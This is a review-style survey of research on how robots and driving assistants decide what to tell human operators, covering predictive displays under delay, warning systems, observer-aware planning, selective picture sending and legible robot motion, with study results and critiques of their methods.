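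| Messages | Reached the goal | Average steps | Log-likelihood of the true state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen by ASE | 100% | 38.55 | -0.72 |
| A random object from those in view | 73% | 70.87 | -1.70 |
| Randomly generated | 2% | 99.99 | -20.44 |

The log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability that the user gave to its true position and direction. A value of -0.72 corresponds to a probability of about 49%, and -1.70 to about 18%. These values are averages of logarithms, so a few badly wrong beliefs lower them a lot. ASE tended to name distinctive objects such as gym equipment, paintings and showers, while the unselected messages often mentioned walls, floors and ceilings. The randomly generated messages presumably included objects that were not in view, which would badly mislead a user who trusted every message.

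The simulation confirms that ASE can improve beliefs as well as scores. But the assistant had an exact model of how the simulated user interpreted each message, which it never has with a person. The simulation is therefore weak evidence of how much ASE improves beliefs when its user model is only roughly right.

### Showing drivers the path ahead

No direct replication of the four studies appears to have been published, so the evidence from people for ASE still comes only from those 12 participants. But researchers have continued to test displays that predict where a remote vehicle will be, as ASE did in the driving game.

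The most informative recent test comes from Cardinaels, Ramakers and colleagues (2026), in *Every Move You Make*. They asked 24 novices to drive a simulated robot across a lunar landscape as quickly as possible, with a delay of 2.56 seconds between a command and its visible result. Everyone drove with four displays, in an order that the researchers varied to balance out practice:

- the delayed video alone
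- the video with timing bars, on which a block for each key press slid along until the command took effect
- the video with a predicted path, drawn as lines on the ground where the driver's commands would take the robot
- the video with the same path inside a shaded cone, which marked how far slipping wheels and rough ground could push the robot off it

| Display | Mean time (seconds) | Long pauses per run | Mental demand (0 to 20) | Unfinished runs |
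| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delayed video alone | 198.5 | 7.79 | 13.21 | 2 of 24 |
| Timing bars | 204.2 | 12.12 | 12.08 | 4 of 24 |
| Predicted path | 138.3 | 3.71 | 7.29 | 0 of 24 |
| Path with cone | 184.8 | 6.69 | 9.25 | 2 of 24 |

The predicted path cut the mean time by 30%, and the median fell from 209.9 to 135.2 seconds (p = 0.008). Drivers also made fewer long pauses, which the researchers defined as at least 2.56 seconds without a command, long enough to see the result of the last one. Each extra pause was associated with about four more seconds of driving. Four fewer pauses would therefore explain only about 16 of the 60 seconds saved, so drivers probably saved time in other ways too, perhaps by making fewer wrong moves.

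The timing bars correctly showed drivers when each command would take effect, but didn't make them any faster. Drivers still had to work out where the robot would be by then, and one said the bars were a distraction. The cone gave drivers more information than the path did, since it also showed how wrong the prediction might be. It made the task feel less demanding than the video alone did, but it did not make drivers significantly faster. One driver mostly looked at the middle of the shaded area.

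This matters for ASE because people may not have time to work out where the robot will be, even from a complete and accurate display. An assistant would choose the simple path over the timing bars only if its user model accounted for the effort of interpreting them.

Cardinaels and colleagues did not measure how well drivers understood the robot's situation, so their study also cannot show whether better beliefs caused the improvement. They did not measure accuracy separately either, because cliffs and barriers kept the robot close to the route. The simulator gave the display the robot's exact position, which a real robot would have to estimate. The delay was constant, and nothing else on the landscape moved. Everyone saw the same display, so the results support showing people predictions but don't test whether fitting those predictions to each person helps.

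*Visual-Haptic Model Mediated Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound* (2025) reports similar results from 15 people who each performed five ultrasound scans through a remote system. A preview image helped them find the right view of a blood vessel sooner, and they reported less mental demand and effort. With the preview, neither their effort nor their completion times differed significantly between no delay and a delay of 500 milliseconds. The study concludes that the preview fully compensated for the delay's effect on effort, but 15 people are too few to rule out a modest difference.

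### When the delay is short

Predictive displays may not help when the delay is short. In *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman, 2025), 29 students drove a simulated car through a city with pedestrians, traffic lights and other vehicles. They drove once with a delay of 50 milliseconds, once with 150 milliseconds, and once with 150 milliseconds and a predictive display, which was a dark shape that extended the car to its predicted position. Delays of about 150 milliseconds are typical of 4G and 5G mobile networks.

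The display did not significantly improve completion times, safety or workload. With a 50-millisecond delay, there were no crashes and three wrong turns. With a 150-millisecond delay, there were three crashes and five wrong turns without the display, and three crashes and two wrong turns with it. These events were so rare that the study could easily have missed a real benefit. The estimated odds of a wrong turn at the same delay were about 80% lower with the display, but the margin of error ran from a 97% reduction to an 80% increase.

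With the display on, drivers braked harder in two of the challenges than with a 50-millisecond delay, and more gently in a third. With dozens of such comparisons, a few would reach significance by chance. But Musicant and colleagues suggest a plausible cause for the hardest braking, which came when drivers turned left across traffic. The dark shape's length is the car's speed multiplied by the delay, so it is 1.5 metres at 10 metres a second and disappears when the car stops. When a driver pulled out, the shape reappeared and may have made the car seem further forward than the driver intended.

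The main reason for the null result is probably that the delay did so little harm. Drivers performed about as well at 150 milliseconds without the display as they did at 50. Two other studies also found that driving gets worse only at delays above 150 milliseconds. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), operators of a mobile robot first became significantly slower and less accurate between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Lim, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Delay Thresholds for Effective Teleoperation in a Mobility System*, had 20 people change lanes between rows of cones at seven delays from 0 to 900 milliseconds. Their distance from the ideal path was about 1.6 times as great at 500 milliseconds as with no delay, and 3.7 times as great at 900. Lim and colleagues place the threshold for worse steering at 300 milliseconds,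 although in their pairwise tests this distance was not significantly greater than with no delay until 500.

Earlier tests that found a benefit mostly used longer delays. Musicant and colleagues describe one by Brudnak in which a 500-millisecond delay reduced drivers' speed by 30% without a predictive display and by 9% with one. In another, by Dybvik and colleagues, 57 people steered a vehicle into a marked zone with a 700-millisecond delay and did 20% better with a prediction. One study of real driving found a benefit at 70 to 150 milliseconds, but it had only five participants, who just took corners and changed lanes. A prediction of the car's position helps more with steering smoothly than with deciding whether to stop at a light or let a pedestrian cross.

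The students liked the display, rating it between 3.5 and 3.7 out of 5, even though it made no measurable difference to their driving. Leslie and colleagues' drivers, by contrast, mostly dismissed a marker that helped them. In Cardinaels and colleagues' study, drivers' opinions matched their performance, and 18 of the 24 ranked the predicted path as the most helpful display.

### Predicting the whole picture

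All the vehicle displays above added something to the real video, whereas ASE replaced the video in the driving game with an image generated by a network. A real street is much harder to generate than a small, simple game that the network has been trained on.

Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation*, tested whether general-purpose video models could predict upcoming camera frames. They had five publicly available models use a few moments of simulated city driving to predict the next eight frames, or about half a second. At 15 frames a second, a model has 67 milliseconds to produce each frame. The fastest model took 1.3 seconds, and its images quickly broke into unrealistic fragments. The most accurate kept the layout of the street but took more than 3 seconds a frame. A larger version of that model was less accurate.

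Khalil and Kwon ran the models as published, on one graphics card. They expect models trained for short predictions and adapted to run faster would do better. They did not compare the predictions with simply repeating the last frame, so even the best model's score does not show that its pictures would be more useful than the delayed video. They also measured error as an average over all the pixels. A pedestrian drawn in the wrong place barely changes that average, but could lead a driver to brake too late.

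## When should a robot interrupt its work to send information?

Predictive displays stay on for a whole drive, and ASE picks an observation at every step of a task. That suits a tilt indicator, which does no harm if left on a player's screen. But a spoken warning takes some of a driver's attention, and a robot that stops to photograph a corridor loses time. With signals like these, the system also has to decide whether to send anything, by comparing the benefit of a message with the attention or time it takes.

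### Starting from the robot's own driving

*MIRROR* (Chen, Fong and Soh, 2022) describes a driver in dense fog. A red car ahead is slowing down and a yellow car is speeding up from behind. The position of a third car, which is green, makes little difference to what the driver should do. The assistant highlights the red car on a head-up display, warns the driver aloud about the yellow one, and leaves out the green one.

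To choose like this, an assistant has to predict what the driver will do with and without each message. A program that learns to imitate drivers only from recordings needs many of them, because it has to learn everything from that data, including how to drive and what people can see through fog. MIRROR's robot first learns the task through trial and error in simulation. Its model of the human is then a copy of its own model with a few small adjustable parts, called implants. A perceptual implant removes whatever the person cannot see, such as cars beyond a certain distance. A policy implant shifts the chosen action to allow for people who drive differently from the robot. Training changes only the implants. As in ASE, the aim is to find the settings that make the person's recorded actions most probable.

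In a simplified driving game, the perceptual implant consisted of four numbers, which set how far the person could see ahead and behind in each of two lanes. MIRROR produced good models of simulated people from four recorded attempts. The rival methods, which learned by imitation, used twice as many recordings and exact data on what the simulated people could see. One of them predicted the recorded actions better than MIRROR did but was much less useful for choosing messages. Chen, Fong and Soh attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the program learned the quirks of its recordings. An assistant must predict how a driver would react to a warning, and a model that predicts unassisted driving well won't necessarily do that.

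The shortcut works only if the person resembles the robot. It also leaves an ambiguity like the one between ignorance and carelessness in ASE. A driver who does not brake for the car ahead may not have seen it, or may be bolder than the robot. Chen, Fong and Soh expect that recordings cannot fully show which explanation is right.

MIRROR chooses messages by simulating what would follow. It predicts the driver's next action, moves the simulated cars accordingly, works out what the driver would see with a given message added, updates the driver's predicted belief, and repeats. It then picks the series of messages with the highest expected total of

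γᵗ × (r(zₜ) − C(ωₜ))

over the coming time steps t. Here r is the reward for how the task is going in state z, C is the cost of the messages ω, and γ is a discount that makes later steps count for less. In the simplified game, highlighting n cars cost 0.01n², so one car cost 0.01 and four cost 0.16. A single spoken message cost 0.03. The assistant stays silent unless a message is likely to improve the driving by more than this.

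### A quieter assistant in the fog

Chen, Fong and Soh tested MIRROR on 21 people, who used a steering wheel and pedals to drive along a simulated motorway in fog. Everyone first drove six rounds without help, and the assistants learned their driver models from those rounds. Everyone then drove six rounds with each of three assistants, in an order that varied between people. One was MIRROR. Another planned its messages the same way but used a driver model trained by imitation. The third used MIRROR's driver model but chose messages by matching beliefs, as ASE does.

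Drivers had significantly fewer collisions with MIRROR than with the imitation-based assistant, and found MIRROR's messages more helpful and better timed. They also had fewer collisions with MIRROR than in the rounds without help, but those rounds always came first, so practice may explain part of that difference.

The belief-matching assistant gave more than five times as many visual and spoken messages as MIRROR, but this did not significantly improve the driving. It kept telling people there was no car behind them. Participants called it "too talkative" and "distracting and annoying".

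This is the most direct evidence against using ASE's objective for warnings, but the comparison changed more than one thing. MIRROR looked ahead and penalized each message, while the belief-matching assistant did neither. Without a penalty, even a tiny improvement in the driver's belief justifies a message. A belief-matching assistant with a penalty might have sent far fewer messages, but the study did not include one. It would still treat the green car and the red one alike, because KL divergence doesn't account for the stakes. MIRROR can distinguish them only because it has a reward function for the task.

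Fourteen of the 21 participants were most comfortable with MIRROR, the quieter assistant, and the other seven with the more talkative belief-matching version. For a drive of more than an hour, 18 would have chosen MIRROR. One person felt "annoyed and safe at the same time" with the talkative assistant, while another wasn't sure that MIRROR was working because it said so little. A redundant message can confirm that the assistant is still monitoring, but MIRROR's reward doesn't account for this benefit.

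### Rewards that depend on a belief

MIRROR predicts the driver's beliefs but earns its reward only from the driving. Sometimes the belief itself is the aim, as when a supervisor needs to know where a robot is heading. In 2021, Miura and Zilberstein, in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, proposed a general way to describe such problems. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a task in which each action leads to a new state with some probability and earns a reward. In the ordinary version, the reward depends only on the state and the action. Their observer-aware version adds three things:

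- a set of "types" that the robot might be, such as one type for each goal it might have
- a rule that turns the history of the robot's states and actions into an observer's belief about its type
- a reward that depends on this belief as well as on the state and action

The observer normally updates the belief by Bayes' rule and assumes that the robot mostly takes actions that suit its goal. The robot can therefore reveal its goal by the way it moves.

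Miura and Zilberstein (2024), in *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication*, added messages. At each step the robot takes one action and sends one message, which may be no message at all. The reward is a weighted average of two parts, one for the task and one for the observer's belief:

R = λ × (task reward, less the cost of any message) + (1 − λ) × (reward for the belief)

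The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the robot ignores the observer, and at 0 it considers only what the observer believes.

Messages are most useful when a robot's actions are ambiguous. In one example, a robot arm sorts rubbish into bins and sometimes drops an item into the wrong one. Someone who sees a bottle land in the trash can't tell whether the arm slipped or the robot doesn't know that bottles should be recycled. The robot can settle this by announcing which bin it is aiming for, but it has to interrupt its work to do so. If the arm rarely slips, its actions are clear enough and the announcement may not be worth the interruption.

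A robot in a maze is heading for goal C, one of five possible goals labelled A to E. Its first moves fit A, C and E but not B or D. It can send the word "green", which describes A, C and D. If messages are always true and all five goals are equally likely at first, sending "green" at once raises the observer's belief in C from 1/5 to 1/3. If the robot waits until its movement has ruled out B and D, the word raises that belief from 1/3 to 1/2. Miura and Zilberstein have their robot wait, so that the word leaves fewer possible goals.

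The message's bigger effect later is not by itself a good reason to wait. Under Bayes' rule, the observer ends up at 1/2 whether the message comes early or late, and an early message gives them a better belief in the meantime. Waiting makes more sense if the robot's next few moves might reveal its goal without a message. For example, a robot that is about to turn towards C can avoid interrupting its work to send one.

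Their observer also learns nothing from silence. In the experiments, it typically expected the robot to stay silent half the time whatever its goal. People may draw conclusions from silence. A driver whose assistant has warned them about several cars could easily take its silence to mean that the road is clear, when the assistant has only calculated that a warning wasn't worth the interruption.

### Why the whole history matters

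In an ordinary Markov decision process, a robot at a given junction has the same best move however it got there, so a computer can work out the best action for each state once and store the answers. This no longer works when the best action also depends on what an observer believes, because the route affects that belief. If the robot reached the junction by a route that revealed its goal, it can continue without sending a message, but if the route was ambiguous, a message may be worthwhile.

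The number of possible histories grows very quickly. At each step, a robot in the maze has nine possible movements and five possible messages, counting silence, which makes 45 combinations. After ten steps there are about 34 quadrillion possible histories.

Some problems have structure that avoids most of this work, but Miura and Zilberstein proved that the general problem is PSPACE-complete, even when the observer follows Bayes' rule. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. The proof uses the observer's belief to record the values of the variables in a logical formula. The variables become true or false one at a time, some by the robot's choice and some by chance. Each variable has its own type, and if the variable becomes false, the observer's belief in that type drops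 to zero. The robot gets its reward only if the recorded values satisfy the formula. Finding the best plan is therefore at least as hard as solving a class of logical puzzles known to be extremely hard.

If the observer follows Bayes' rule, the planner can forget the history and keep only the current state and the observer's current belief. Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025) showed in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* that this still works when the observer sees only part of what happens, as long as the robot knows what the observer has seen. Their version also covers facts that change during the task, such as a goal that the robot switches halfway through. But a belief is a set of probabilities, which can take infinitely many values, so the planner cannot store an answer for each one. Reusing the answer for a similar belief is risky, because a tiny change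 in belief can make a plan's value jump.

In practice, planners accept a good answer that may not be the best. Monte Carlo tree search simulates many possible futures and spends more time on the choices that have done well so far. In Miura and Zilberstein's first experiments, an exact method could not solve some of the problems within an hour and two gigabytes of memory, while tree search made the robot's intentions clearer on nearly all of them. In 2024 they made the search more efficient by splitting each step into a choice of message and a choice of movement. Sending "blue" on the way to a green goal is a bad idea whichever way the robot moves, but an ordinary search has to try it with all nine movements before rejecting it. The split helped most in the rubbish-sorting problem and rarely made results worse.

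All these tests used simulated observers, who did nothing but watch.

### Sending pictures from a maze

*IG-MCTS* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a person guiding a robot that has to reach several targets in a simulated maze. The robot sees its immediate surroundings accurately, while the person has a map of the whole maze with some of the walls wrong. The person draws a route for the robot on the map. At each step the robot can move or send a picture from its camera, and the person can use the picture to correct the map and draw a better route.

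To decide whether a picture is worth sending, the robot has to predict what the person will do with it. The researchers recruited people online to edit maze maps after seeing a robot's path and pictures, then trained a neural network on the 113 episodes they collected. The network takes the person's current map, the robot's recent path and the part of the maze that the picture shows. For each square of the map, it estimates the probability that the person will add a wall there and the probability that they will remove one.

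The network learned to predict people's mistakes as well as their corrections. In one test, a person looking down a hallway added a distant wall and missed a nearer one, probably because the distant wall was in the centre of the picture and lined up with a wall already on the map. In another, a person misjudged the distance to a nearby wall and drew it in the wrong place. The network predicted both mistakes. A simpler model, which based the chance of an edit only on the wall's distance, gave the first edit a low probability. In mazes new to the network, it predicted edits much better than the simpler model, even when the researchers fitted the simpler model to the test data.

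The robot plans with Monte Carlo tree search, and each simulated future includes both its own path and the person's map. The robot earns points for reaching targets and loses points for each step, for straying from the person's route and for revisiting squares. The search gives every unexplored square a 50% chance of containing a wall. Sending a picture earns points for the expected number of edits to the map, which is the sum of the network's output probabilities. In a 2025 version of the study, the robot also lost 10 points for each picture, plus one for every step remaining on the person's route. It was therefore less likely to interrupt a long route that it had just begun.

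This produced some sensible behaviour. When a person's route went past an opening they didn't know about, the robot stopped at the entrance, turned and sent a picture of it. It also tended to face corners, so that one picture showed both walls.

In the 2025 version, 10 graduate students each used three methods in two mazes. With teleoperation, they steered the robot themselves. With instruction-following, they drew routes, which the robot followed until something blocked its way.

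| Method | Pictures sent (MB) | Robot steps | Map accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teleoperation | 86.69 | 481.6 | 18.8% |
| Instruction-following | 75.94 | 421.9 | 42.5% |
| Robot chooses when to send pictures | 2.25 | 407.1 | 49.3% |

The third method cut communication by 97%. It also did better on steps and map accuracy, but the researchers did not establish these differences statistically, and results varied widely between people. The standard deviation of its step count was 108, while its lead over instruction-following was only 15 steps.

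The saving in communication is large partly because the other two methods sent a picture at every step. At 180 kilobytes a picture, 75.94 MB is exactly one picture for each of the 421.9 steps. The third method sent 12 or 13 pictures in about 407 steps. People can therefore manage with far fewer pictures, but this doesn't show that the search picked good moments to send them. A robot that sent a picture every 33 steps, or only when a wall blocked its way, would have used about as little data or possibly less. The study didn't include a comparison like that, so it didn't test the timing.

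The eye-tracking results have a similar limit. People looked back and forth between the camera view and the map about 46 times a minute when they steered, 35 times with instruction-following and 33 times with chosen pictures, so most of the drop came from no longer having to steer. In the 2026 version, 14 graduate students again had smaller pupils and shifted their gaze less often than with teleoperation, both signs of less mental effort. If a robot needs attention only now and then, one person might be able to supervise several, although pictures from different robots could then arrive at the same time.

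### Rewarding a change for the worse

The reward for a picture measures how much the person's map will change, regardless of whether the changes are correct. The robot earns the same number of points whether the person adds a wall that exists or one that doesn't. If a person draws a false wall after one picture and erases it after the next, the robot earns points for both changes, even though the map is the same as before.

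If people only ever made correct edits, this would not matter, because every change would be an improvement. But the network predicts mistakes too, and the search counts them as gains. For example, the robot might have a choice of two pictures:

- A clear view of a junction. The network gives a 90% chance that the person will fix each of two errors on the map. The expected number of edits is 1.8, and the map ends up with 1.8 fewer errors on average.
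- A long corridor where distances are hard to judge. The network gives a 70% chance that the person will fix one error, and a 70% chance for each of two correct squares that the person will spoil it. The expected number of edits is 2.1, but the map ends up with 0.7 more errors on average.

The search prefers the corridor. ASE would choose the junction, because it would count the spoiled squares against the corridor.

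The maze robot could do the same with information it already has. It has a record of the walls in the squares it has seen, and the network gives separate probabilities for adding and removing a wall in each square. The robot could add a point for each expected correction and subtract one for each expected mistake. In unexplored squares, where it assigns a wall a 50% probability, a change would score zero on average. The robot would still need to identify the walls it has seen correctly, which is easy in a simulator and harder with a real camera.

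Chen, Zhao and colleagues kept the original reward in the 2026 version. They say it captures how far the robot's actions "refine" the person's perception, but the formula still measures only how much that perception changes. This may have done little harm in their mazes, since the pictures were accurate and maps were, if anything, better with this method than with the others. Nobody has run the same search with a reward for accuracy, so the size of the harm is unknown.

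A more accurate map is not always worth an interruption, because the corrected part may be nowhere near the robot's route. The household robot in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* first lists the objects that, by its own record, are not where the person thinks they are. It then asks a language model which of them matter for what the person is about to do, such as cooking a meal, and mentions only those.

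How often the robot interrupts depends heavily on how it queries the language model. When the robot gave the model the whole list of objects at once, the model found 86% of the relevant ones, but only 56% of its picks were relevant. When the robot asked about each object separately, the model found only 41% of the relevant objects, but 77% of its picks were relevant. The study favours the second approach because it expects people to prefer fewer recommendations to wrong ones. It did not test this on people, and the simulated person in its experiments noticed everything within view. The preference seems reasonable when the object is a missing saucepan. But the study also suggests using such a robot to warn factory workers about hazards they haven't noticed, and there a missed warning could do far more harm than an unnecessary one.

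## What does it cost a robot to make its movements easy to read?

A robot that reveals its goal by the way it moves does not have to interrupt its work to send a picture or message. When two people clear a table and one reaches for a bottle, the other picks up the plate next to it without asking. But the path that reveals a robot's goal soonest is often not the shortest, so the robot may have to travel further, take longer or move in a way that people find odd.

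### Clear motion and expected motion

Roboticists tended to assume that if a robot moved as people expected, its goal would be obvious. In 2013, Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa argued that the two can conflict. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give a fuller account of the idea, which rests on two definitions:

- *Legible* motion lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.
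- *Predictable* motion matches what an observer would expect if they already knew the goal.

They compare this to handwriting. People write a diary with little effort, in the style that anyone who knows them would expect, but take more care over a note that someone else has to read.

If there is only one object on a table, a straight reach towards it is both predictable and legible. But if two objects stand close together, straight reaches towards them look almost the same at first. The observer can't tell which object the robot is reaching for until the arm is near it, even though the robot is moving as they would expect. To reveal its goal sooner, the robot has to bend its path away from the other object, which makes the motion less predictable.

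### Inferring a goal from part of a path

To plan a legible path, a robot needs a model of how an observer infers its goal. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that the observer expects the robot to be efficient. Efficiency is defined by a cost, C, such as the length of the path, and a path becomes exponentially less probable as its cost rises. Combining this with Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal G once the robot has moved from its start S to a position Q:

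P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

P(G) is the probability that the observer gave to the goal before the robot moved. V_G(Q) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to the goal, and V_G(S) is the lowest cost from the start. The sign "∝" means that the results still have to be rescaled so that they add up to one. The fraction compares the cost of reaching the goal by way of the path so far with the cost of going there directly. (Strictly, the observer should consider every way in which the robot might finish its path. The formula uses only the cheapest, which is an approximation.)

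Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0) and has two equally likely goals, on the left at (−3, 4) and on the right at (3, 4). The cost of a path is its length. Both goals are 5 units from the start, so the observer only has to compare the remaining distances.

- If the robot moves one unit straight towards the right goal, it is then 4 units from that goal and 4.82 from the left one. The probability of the right goal is 1 / (1 + e^−0.82), or 69%.
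- If the robot moves one unit sideways to (1, 0), it is 4.47 units from the right goal and 5.66 from the left one. The probability of the right goal is 1 / (1 + e^−1.19), or 77%.

The sideways move makes less progress towards the goal on the right, but it is better evidence of where the robot is going because it takes the robot away from the goal on the left. The path is 5.47 units long instead of 5, an increase of 9%. It is also less predictable, as an observer who already knew the goal would consider it about 62% as probable as the straight path.

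The legibility score extends this to a whole path. It averages the probability that the observer gives to the true goal, with more weight on the early part of the motion:

Legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

A simple choice for the weight f(t) is T − t, where T is the total duration, so that the weight falls steadily to zero. At a constant speed, the straight path in the example scores 0.77 and the detour through (1, 0) scores 0.81. The detour's advantage comes entirely from the first part of the motion. After three units of travel, the straight path is slightly ahead, at 96% against 95%, so the detour is useful only if the observer has to act early.

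Both ASE and the legibility score favor bringing an observer's belief closer to the truth. ASE chooses the best observation for the present moment, while the legibility score evaluates a complete path. A robot using the score can therefore start more slowly towards its goal if this makes the motion clearer overall.

### Do people see the difference?

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a reach towards one of two nearby objects. The videos showed a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human whose head was out of view. For each, the researchers made two paths, one that scored higher for predictability and one that scored higher for legibility.

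Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the robot's goal. They earned nothing for a wrong answer and more for an earlier correct one. Their scores averaged 6.75 with the legible paths and 5.73 with the predictable ones, a statistically significant but small difference. Random guesses at random times would have averaged about 2.5.

Other participants knew the goal, imagined the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. The predictable paths scored 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale, but this did not hold for HERB. Many people had expected HERB to follow something like the legible path. The researchers asked five more people what they expected and why, and got five different answers. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would have to go around the other object, and another thought HERB could move only one joint at a time.

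These answers show a weakness in the method. The formula depends on what the observer considers efficient, and people disagree about that for an unfamiliar machine. A straight line is a good guess for a dot on a screen, but it might not be for an arm with seven joints. A robot could learn what a particular person considers efficient from examples of the motion that person expects. People could also get used to the robot, but Dragan and Srinivasa found that practice helped little when the motion was unnatural.

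### Why unlimited exaggeration fails

Once a robot can score a path, it can search for a better one. In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa started with the most predictable path and had a computer repeatedly adjust it to raise its legibility score. The paths began to curve away from the wrong object. Animators also exaggerate movement to make it easier to read, but nobody had programmed the robot to do so.

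With two goals and a cost based on squared speed, pushing the path further from the wrong goal provably always raises the score. The search therefore has no stopping point, and the best path according to the formula would be infinitely exaggerated.

The formula is flawed because it compares the two goals only with each other. Suppose that the robot in the earlier example slides ten units to the right, far past the right goal, before turning back to it. Its whole path will be 3.6 times as long as necessary, yet at the turning point the formula gives the right goal a probability of 99.6%. The cost of the path so far is the same for both goals, so it cancels out. The formula favors the right goal because the detour, though a very inefficient way to reach either goal, is even worse for reaching the left one.

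A person who saw this would probably consider a third explanation that the formula leaves out, such as a fault in the robot or a goal somewhere else. Under the model's rule, a path this wasteful is about 470,000 times less probable than a direct one, so an observer who gave even a small chance to a fault would soon find it the better explanation.

Dragan and Srinivasa addressed this by limiting how strange the path could become. The computer could raise the legibility score only while the path's cost stayed at or below a limit, β. They call the set of permitted paths a "trust region" because it is where they trust their model of the observer.

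### Finding the limit

To find a good value for β, the researchers recruited 320 people online and obtained 297 usable responses. Each person watched a slow, 28-second video of a dot moving towards one of two goals, and stopped it when they felt confident about which one. One of the seven versions of the video showed the most predictable path, and the others showed the most legible paths with cost limits of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320.

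All the paths with limits of 20 or more were significantly more legible than the predictable one. Mean legibility was highest at a limit of 40. It did not fall significantly at higher limits, although Dragan and Srinivasa had expected it to. This may be because of how they measured legibility. With the most exaggerated path, people either guessed the goal near the beginning or waited until the end, so the score captured little of what they thought in between.

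A follow-up study therefore showed 90 people only the first half of a video. The paths were the predictable one and those with limits of 40 and 320. People were most accurate and most confident with the limit of 40. (Both papers print a p-value of 0.45 for the difference in confidence between 40 and 320, which is almost certainly a misprint, because the reported test statistic, t(57) = 2.43, corresponds to about 0.02.) With the limit of 320, people were much more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal (p < 0.001).

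The follow-up supports the idea that the observer model fails when motion looks strange. The number 40 depends on the units of the cost and the layout of the scene, so the study doesn't establish it as a general limit. Closer goals require more exaggeration. The limit may also need to be lower for a human or humanlike arm, since people in the earlier study seemed to lose confidence sooner when a human moved a little unusually.

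A legible path can look strange, and it can also reduce a robot's safety margin. When Dragan and Srinivasa added an obstacle to the scene, the legible path passed closer to it than an observer would expect, because that route took the robot further from the wrong goal.

### Working beside the robot

People who watch a video have nothing else to do, but in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders alongside a real two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the person had to work out which one and collect the matching ingredients. Each person worked with legible, predictable and "functional" motion. Functional motion avoids collisions but can take a roundabout route, and the researchers deliberately picked paths that hid the robot's goal.

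When the cups were close together, people took 33% less time to identify the right one with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster. When the cups were further apart, legible motion had no advantage, because predictable motion was clear enough. Functional motion was much worse than either.

The time saved did not clearly shorten the whole task. Fifteen people finished sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, but the average difference was not statistically significant. Some people identified the right cup early and then looked back at the robot to check, which slowed them down. They might check less as they gained experience with the robot, but the study was too short to tell.

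The experiment also did not measure the drawbacks of legible motion for the robot. Dragan and colleagues gave every motion the same duration, so the robot moved faster along the longer legible paths. A robot already moving at its top speed could not speed up, so it would arrive later.

Twelve of the 18 participants preferred the legible motion. They also tended to rate it as more predictable than the motion designed to be predictable, and some even called it direct or efficient. In a follow-up, 16 people watched videos without needing to infer a goal, and about 70% chose the predictable motion as closer to what they had expected. People seem to have come to see a motion as the natural one when it made their task easier. If so, people who benefit from legible motion may not notice how unusual it is.

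### When a straight path is as clear

Most of these tests had only two possible goals in any ambiguous situation. A bend to the right is good evidence for the right-hand goal if nothing lies further to the right. Adding a third goal at (9, 4) to the earlier example changes the result. If the robot moves one unit straight towards the goal at (3, 4), the observer gives that goal a probability of 43% and the new one 38%. If the robot exaggerates by moving one unit sideways instead, the observer gives the correct goal only 36% and favours the new one, at 53%.

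In *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths*, Zhao, Shome and colleagues tested a crowded scene with a real robot. Thirty people sat near the robot, which had a row of 15 coloured cups in front of it, ten of them within reach. They turned a pointer towards the cup they thought the robot was reaching for. Each person saw 150 eight-second movements of five kinds.

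On average, people settled on the right cup soonest when the robot's hand moved in a straight line and pointed at the cup all the way. An exaggerated curve with the hand pointing at the cup came second. Pairwise tests found no significant difference between the two, but the curve took a longer route and showed no advantage.

Where the hand pointed mattered more. When the hand followed the same straight line but pointed down at the table, people took significantly longer to settle on the right cup. Pointing the hand does not lengthen the path, so it may be a more efficient way to reveal a goal than bending the path. People took longest to interpret the motion that moved the robot's joints as little as possible. It often overshot the cup and came back, which can look inefficient to a person even though it is efficient for the joints.

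Exaggeration can also fail with only two objects. For *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions* (2018), Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues first watched 14 people reach for one of two bottles. When the researchers asked them to make their intention clear, the participants slowed down, opened their hand earlier in the movement and often changed their grip, but seldom made a noticeable detour. The researchers then gave a simulated arm these features and showed videos of it to 30 other people.

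They scored each correct guess by the fraction of the video that had passed and gave each wrong guess a score of 1, so lower scores were better. The average was 0.53 with no special features and 0.63 with exaggeration alone, which was significantly worse. Slower motion combined with a different grip averaged 0.46, and all four features together gave the best score, 0.44. Because the score is a fraction of the video's length, it does not show that people recognised slower motions in fewer seconds.

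Kebüde and colleagues suggest that exaggeration may have failed because people saw the arm on a flat screen from a single viewpoint. The robot always exaggerated sideways, and the researchers did not adjust its path to what the viewer could see. Viewpoint is also a more general problem. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa point out that earlier planners assumed observers could see the robot's exact position at every moment. From some angles, though, a large sideways movement looks like almost no movement.

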